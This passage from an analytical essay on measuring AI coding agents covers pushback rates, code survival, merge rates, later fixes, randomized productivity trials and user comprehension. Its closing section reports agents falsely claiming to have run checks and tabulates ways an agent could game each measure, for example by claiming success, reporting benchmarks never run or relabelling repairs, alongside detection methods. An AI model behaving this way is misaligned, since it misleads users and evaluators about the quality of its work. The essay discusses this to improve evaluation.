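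Separate rankings for different kinds of work are an obvious solution, and Arena's seven categories are a step towards this, but the number of votes is again a problem. In February, Arena (2026) reported a margin of error of 17 points for a model with 1,625 votes and 8 points for one with 16,009. If December's 218,358 votes were spread evenly, each entry would have about 2,650 votes and a margin of roughly 13 points. Dividing those votes equally among seven categories would give each entry about 380 votes per category and widen the margin to about 35 points, nearly twice the leader's advantage.

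Arena's AutoEval, introduced in July, could fill some of these gaps. Arena trained a model on millions of past votes and uses its votes to rank new models in under an hour. For models released after its training data ended, this ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. Arena can also choose which requests the model votes on, so it could produce a ranking for accounting software alone. That ranking would still reflect past voters' preferences. If few of those voters were accountants, more automatic votes would reduce the margin of error without showing what accountants prefer.

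## Evidence from everyday use

Records of ordinary work come from people who know what their requests meant. An accountant exporting last month's unpaid orders for an auditor, for example, will notice a missing column that a voter on a test website would overlook. The records can also show whether anyone kept the code and whether it later needed repair. But people choose what to give an agent, which agent to use and how carefully to check the result, and these choices all affect the figures.

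### How often users object

*SWE-chat* collects sessions from developers who install a logging tool made by the company Entire and publish the logs with their code. The first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions and 63,000 user prompts from just over 200 repositories. About 85% of the data came from Claude Code.

A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each prompt together with the conversation before it and chose one of four labels:

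- *Correction*: the user redirects the agent, for example by supplying missing information.
- *Rejection*: the user refuses or undoes the work without saying what should replace it.
- *Failure report*: the user says that the result doesn't work.
- *Non-pushback*: the user moves on, asks a question or requests something new.

Users pushed back in 39% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 5%, a total of 44%. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 1.4% of turns. In the September version, which has about three times as many sessions, users pushed back or interrupted in 50% of turns and agents asked questions in about 3%.

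The labels contain many errors. On whether a prompt was pushback at all, the model matched the researchers' agreed answer for 79 of 100 prompts. If it mislabels pushback and other prompts at the same rate, an observed pushback rate of 39% corresponds to a true rate of about 31%. It was also instructed to favour the pushback label when it was uncertain and the message contained words such as "wrong" or "never mind".

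Even a correct label doesn't show what caused the objection, as in these three sessions. In one, the user asked the agent to update a README file, and it started running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word, so the agent had clearly misread the intent. In another, the user first wanted to hide a command and later decided to remove it, which the agent could hardly have foreseen. In the third, the agent reported a successful fix, but the feature was still broken. That agent may have understood the request and found the bug too hard.

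The correction label covers both of the first two cases, including "I said X not Y" as well as "on second thought, skip the tests". Complete changes of goal are probably a minority, since the researchers classed the user as a "mind changer" in only 5% to 10% of sessions, but smaller changes of mind can occur in any session. Annotators could separate the causes by checking whether the agent already had the information in the user's objection. If the accountant replies "Only the filtered ones", the objection counts against the agent because the filter was visible on the page. If the accountant asks for an extra column that nobody had mentioned, the objection may not count against the agent.

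Despite frequent pushback, a model grader gave 90% of the April sessions at least 50 points out of 100 for success. That figure is probably too high, because the logs reach the dataset only when the user commits something. A user who gives up on the agent and discards its work may leave no record.

### Different agents get different work

In the September data, users pushed back on 74% of prompts about visual interfaces, one of the two highest rates among 20 kinds of work. An agent that people often use for interfaces will therefore look worse than one used for other work. This can reverse a comparison, making the better agent look like the worse one.

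| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pushback on interface work | 70% | 74% |
| Pushback on other work | 30% | 34% |
| Share of turns spent on interfaces | 50% | 10% |
| Overall pushback | 50% | 38% |

Agent A does better on both kinds of work and still gets more pushback overall. An evaluator can correct for this by comparing the agents separately on each kind of work. This kind of correction only works for differences that the logs record. User skill is harder to adjust for because experts write clearer requests, which should reduce pushback, but also notice more faults, which should increase it.

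In a Stanford database entry for *SWE-chat*, a turn counts as accepted if the user's next message doesn't push back. The entry also lists as a limitation that only one system answered each prompt, so the data can't show what another agent would have done with the same request. Replaying the recorded sessions with another agent would allow that comparison, but a simulated user would have to replace the real one.

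### How much of the code survives

*SWE-chat* also compares the lines an agent wrote with the lines in the resulting commit:

coding efficiency = agent-written lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote.

In April this was 44%. Users deleted another 42% of the lines, and the agent or the user rewrote most of the rest. Some deleted code may have been temporary, such as a script for finding a bug, so deletion doesn't always mean the work was useless. But users rarely seem to have moved the code elsewhere. In a later check of 100 deletions, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form in 92 cases.

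How much of an agent's code survives depends on how closely the user looks at it. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which the researchers call vibe coding, 59% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 38% in sessions where the user and agent both contributed. Yet the vibe-coded commits introduced 0.76 detectable security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.14 for the shared ones. The vibe coders may have been doing riskier work, since their commits also fixed more weaknesses, but the higher survival rate is not evidence of safer code.

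By September, coding efficiency had risen to 59.4%. An increase in vibe coding explains at most part of the rise, because at April's rates efficiency would have reached only 59.0% even if every session had been vibe coding, and only about half of recent sessions were. Agents may have improved, or users may have become less strict. The sample also grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell to 69%.

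### Whether projects merge the work

Someone other than the person who gave the agent its task usually reviews the agent's pull request. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) compared 1,130 agent pull requests meant to improve performance with 1,130 human ones. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the humans'. The researchers drew equal numbers of agent and human pull requests from each week, so a general change in review standards should affect both groups. They did not match the changes by project, programming language or contributor.

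Rejection can also have little to do with the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study of rejected agent pull requests in which the most common reasons were abandonment by reviewers, duplication of other work, and failed builds or tests. Only failed builds or tests are direct evidence of a faulty change.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) takes performance fixes only from projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, which somewhat reduces the differences between projects. But there were only 375 fixes across 810 such projects, so most of the projects can't have supplied both an agent's fix and a human's. Of the fixes that were no longer open, these projects merged 40% of the agents' and 79% of the humans'.

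| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 40% | 79% |
| Approved by another party | 24% | 41% |
| Merged, among those approved | 95% | 94% |

Multiplying the last two rows shows that about 23% of the agents' fixes and 39% of the humans' were both approved and merged. Another 17% of the agents' fixes and 40% of the humans' were merged without a recorded approval, and this group accounts for more than half of the 39-point gap in merge rates. Many of the humans were probably trusted contributors who could merge their own work, which an agent usually can't do. In the project crewAI, the same code deletion succeeded under a human's name and stalled under a bot account, so the code can't explain the different outcomes.

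The text of a pull request can be more informative than the decision to accept or reject it. Peng and colleagues found that humans reported a measurement for 45.8% of changes aimed at a resource such as time or memory, but for only 25.2% of simple clean-ups. Agents did so for 42.3% and 37.8%, respectively. The humans seem to have judged when a reviewer would need numbers, while the agents supplied them almost regardless of need. This is weak evidence of poor judgement, since an unnecessary measurement does little harm. Both groups often left out drawbacks: of 96 changes that reported a speed gain from storing data for reuse, only 17 also reported that the program used more memory.

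### Whether somebody has to fix it later

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job*, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones to see whether they needed repair. They identified fixes in three steps:

1. A program looked for later pull requests in the same project that merged within 30 days, were classed as fixes and edited at least one of the same files. Files that change all the time, such as changelogs, didn't count.
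2. Two of the researchers read 50 pairs and judged whether the later change repaired something that the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45.
3. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the other 4,716 pairs. When a researcher checked a sample of the fixes it had identified, 90% were correct.

The reading was essential because the first step found a possible fix for 22.9% of the agent changes that could be followed for 30 days, but only 4.5% had a verified fix.

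During the period both groups shared, 3.68% of agent changes and 2.34% of human changes needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The comparison is based on 74 agent changes and 95 human changes that needed fixes. The work dates from December 2024 to July 2025, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

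Agents and humans may also have worked on different kinds of tasks. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, perhaps because harder jobs take more attempts and leave more bugs. Some of the later fixes may also repair faults that a reviewer would have caught, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier work in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review.

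A bigger problem may be that the researchers searched for fixes only among the pull requests in their dataset, which appears to include only a small sample of the human ones. Peng and colleagues counted 6,618 human pull requests in the dataset before any filtering for merged work, but about 1.5 million in the same projects over 17 months. The search may therefore have missed many fixes by humans. These would mostly be repairs to human work, since humans made 89% of the recorded fixes to human work, while 70% of the fixes to agent work were made by the same agent that wrote it. The true difference could be much smaller than 1.62, or absent.

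A 30-day limit is also more likely to catch ordinary bugs than architectural mistakes. Half of the fixes arrived within a week, but an architectural mistake such as a copied permission check could stay harmless for a year.

### Letting chance decide who uses AI

Random assignment removes some of these confounds. In METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task and compared how long the tasks took. The trial is now mostly of historical interest because it used AI tools from February to June 2025.

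Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had listed the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, and each worked both with and without it, so task choice and user skill are unlikely explanations. Willison also notes a surprising difference between the developers' estimates and the actual times, which is a reason to distrust measures that depend on how helpful an agent seemed.

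METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

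Some developers found AI so useful that they refused to take part in the study because they might have to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this problem worse.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts the time by 10% on 70 of them and by 70% on the other 30. The average saving is 28%. If the developer submits only the 70 tasks with the smaller saving, the trial will measure 10%, however carefully the researchers assign them.

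Some people also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran agents in the background while doing something else, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

Time is also an incomplete measure of judgement. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or the number of tests and documents they wrote, differed when they worked with and without AI. A better way to compare agents would be to assign one of two agents to each task at random. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the researchers could count corrections and later fixes as well as hours. Agent Arena already assigns models at random, but the signals it used at launch each came from a single session.

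### What users understand afterwards

A user who will have to change the code later also needs to understand it. *(Im)Paired Programming*, published in July 2026, tested this with 54 computer science students who built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files, while the other used a chatbot that gave only short, general code snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

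The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Finally, both groups had 20 minutes to add three features, such as a reset button, with the chatbot as their only help.

Students who used the agent finished the game faster and more accurately but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They still did slightly better when adding the features. The researchers attribute this to better starting code, because the advantage reverses when they adjust for how well each student had done on the original game. That adjustment is debatable, because the better starting code was itself an effect of the agent, and students with equally good games in the two groups may have differed in ability. The unadjusted result matters more to someone who just wants the next feature.

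The questions may also exaggerate the harm. Half of them tested whether students could recall what was in their code, which a programmer can normally look up. The agent users did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on predicting how the website would behave if a particular piece of code changed, which is perhaps the most useful thing for a maintainer to know. The study is good evidence that the students remembered less of their code, but weaker evidence that they couldn't maintain it. It also used only one small task and an old model, GPT-4.1.

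Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let the changes through automatically. But the first group also knew more about web programming before they started, which may explain some of the difference, and the two groups had only seven and six students.

Poor understanding can distort the other measures too. An accountant who can't read the export code won't object to a copied permission check or delete it. The agent will get less pushback and more of its code will survive because the user can't judge it.

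### Pleasing the user in the moment

An agent could exploit this by claiming to have run checks that it hadn't, as some agents in Agent Arena did. If the accountant believes the claim and moves on, the turn counts as accepted. A company that trained its agent to avoid pushback could therefore unintentionally reward false claims. The other measures have similar weaknesses.

| Measure | How an agent could score better without working better | How an evaluator could detect it |
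|---|---|---|
| Pushback per turn | Claim success, or divide a job into many easy turns | Check the claims and count corrections per finished job |
| Surviving code | Commit the code before the user has read it | See how much remains after a month |
| Merge rate | Attempt only easy changes, or report benchmarks it never ran | Compare similar changes and rerun the benchmarks |
| Later fixes | Describe a repair as a new feature | Read later changes whatever their label |
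| Time per task | Leave out tests and documentation | Have someone review the work without knowing how it was made |
| User understanding | Coach the user on the names of functions | Ask the user to make a change alone |

Some of this would require little change in behaviour, since agents in *SWE-chat* already often end a turn with a version-control command, such as a commit. Peng and colleagues found that the share of agents' performance evidence that came mainly from benchmarks rose from 31.6% to 60.1% in a year, slightly above the human share. They can't tell whether agents got better at measuring performance or only at imitating reports by people who had measured it.

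Tracking the same piece of work with several measures would make deception harder. A false claim of success may prevent an immediate objection, but the code may still need repair later. Because *SWE-chat* links sessions to commits in public projects, researchers could take the sessions that ended without complaint and search the following months for fixes to the same code. They would also need to record how much the code was used, because faults in unused code are likely to go unnoticed.
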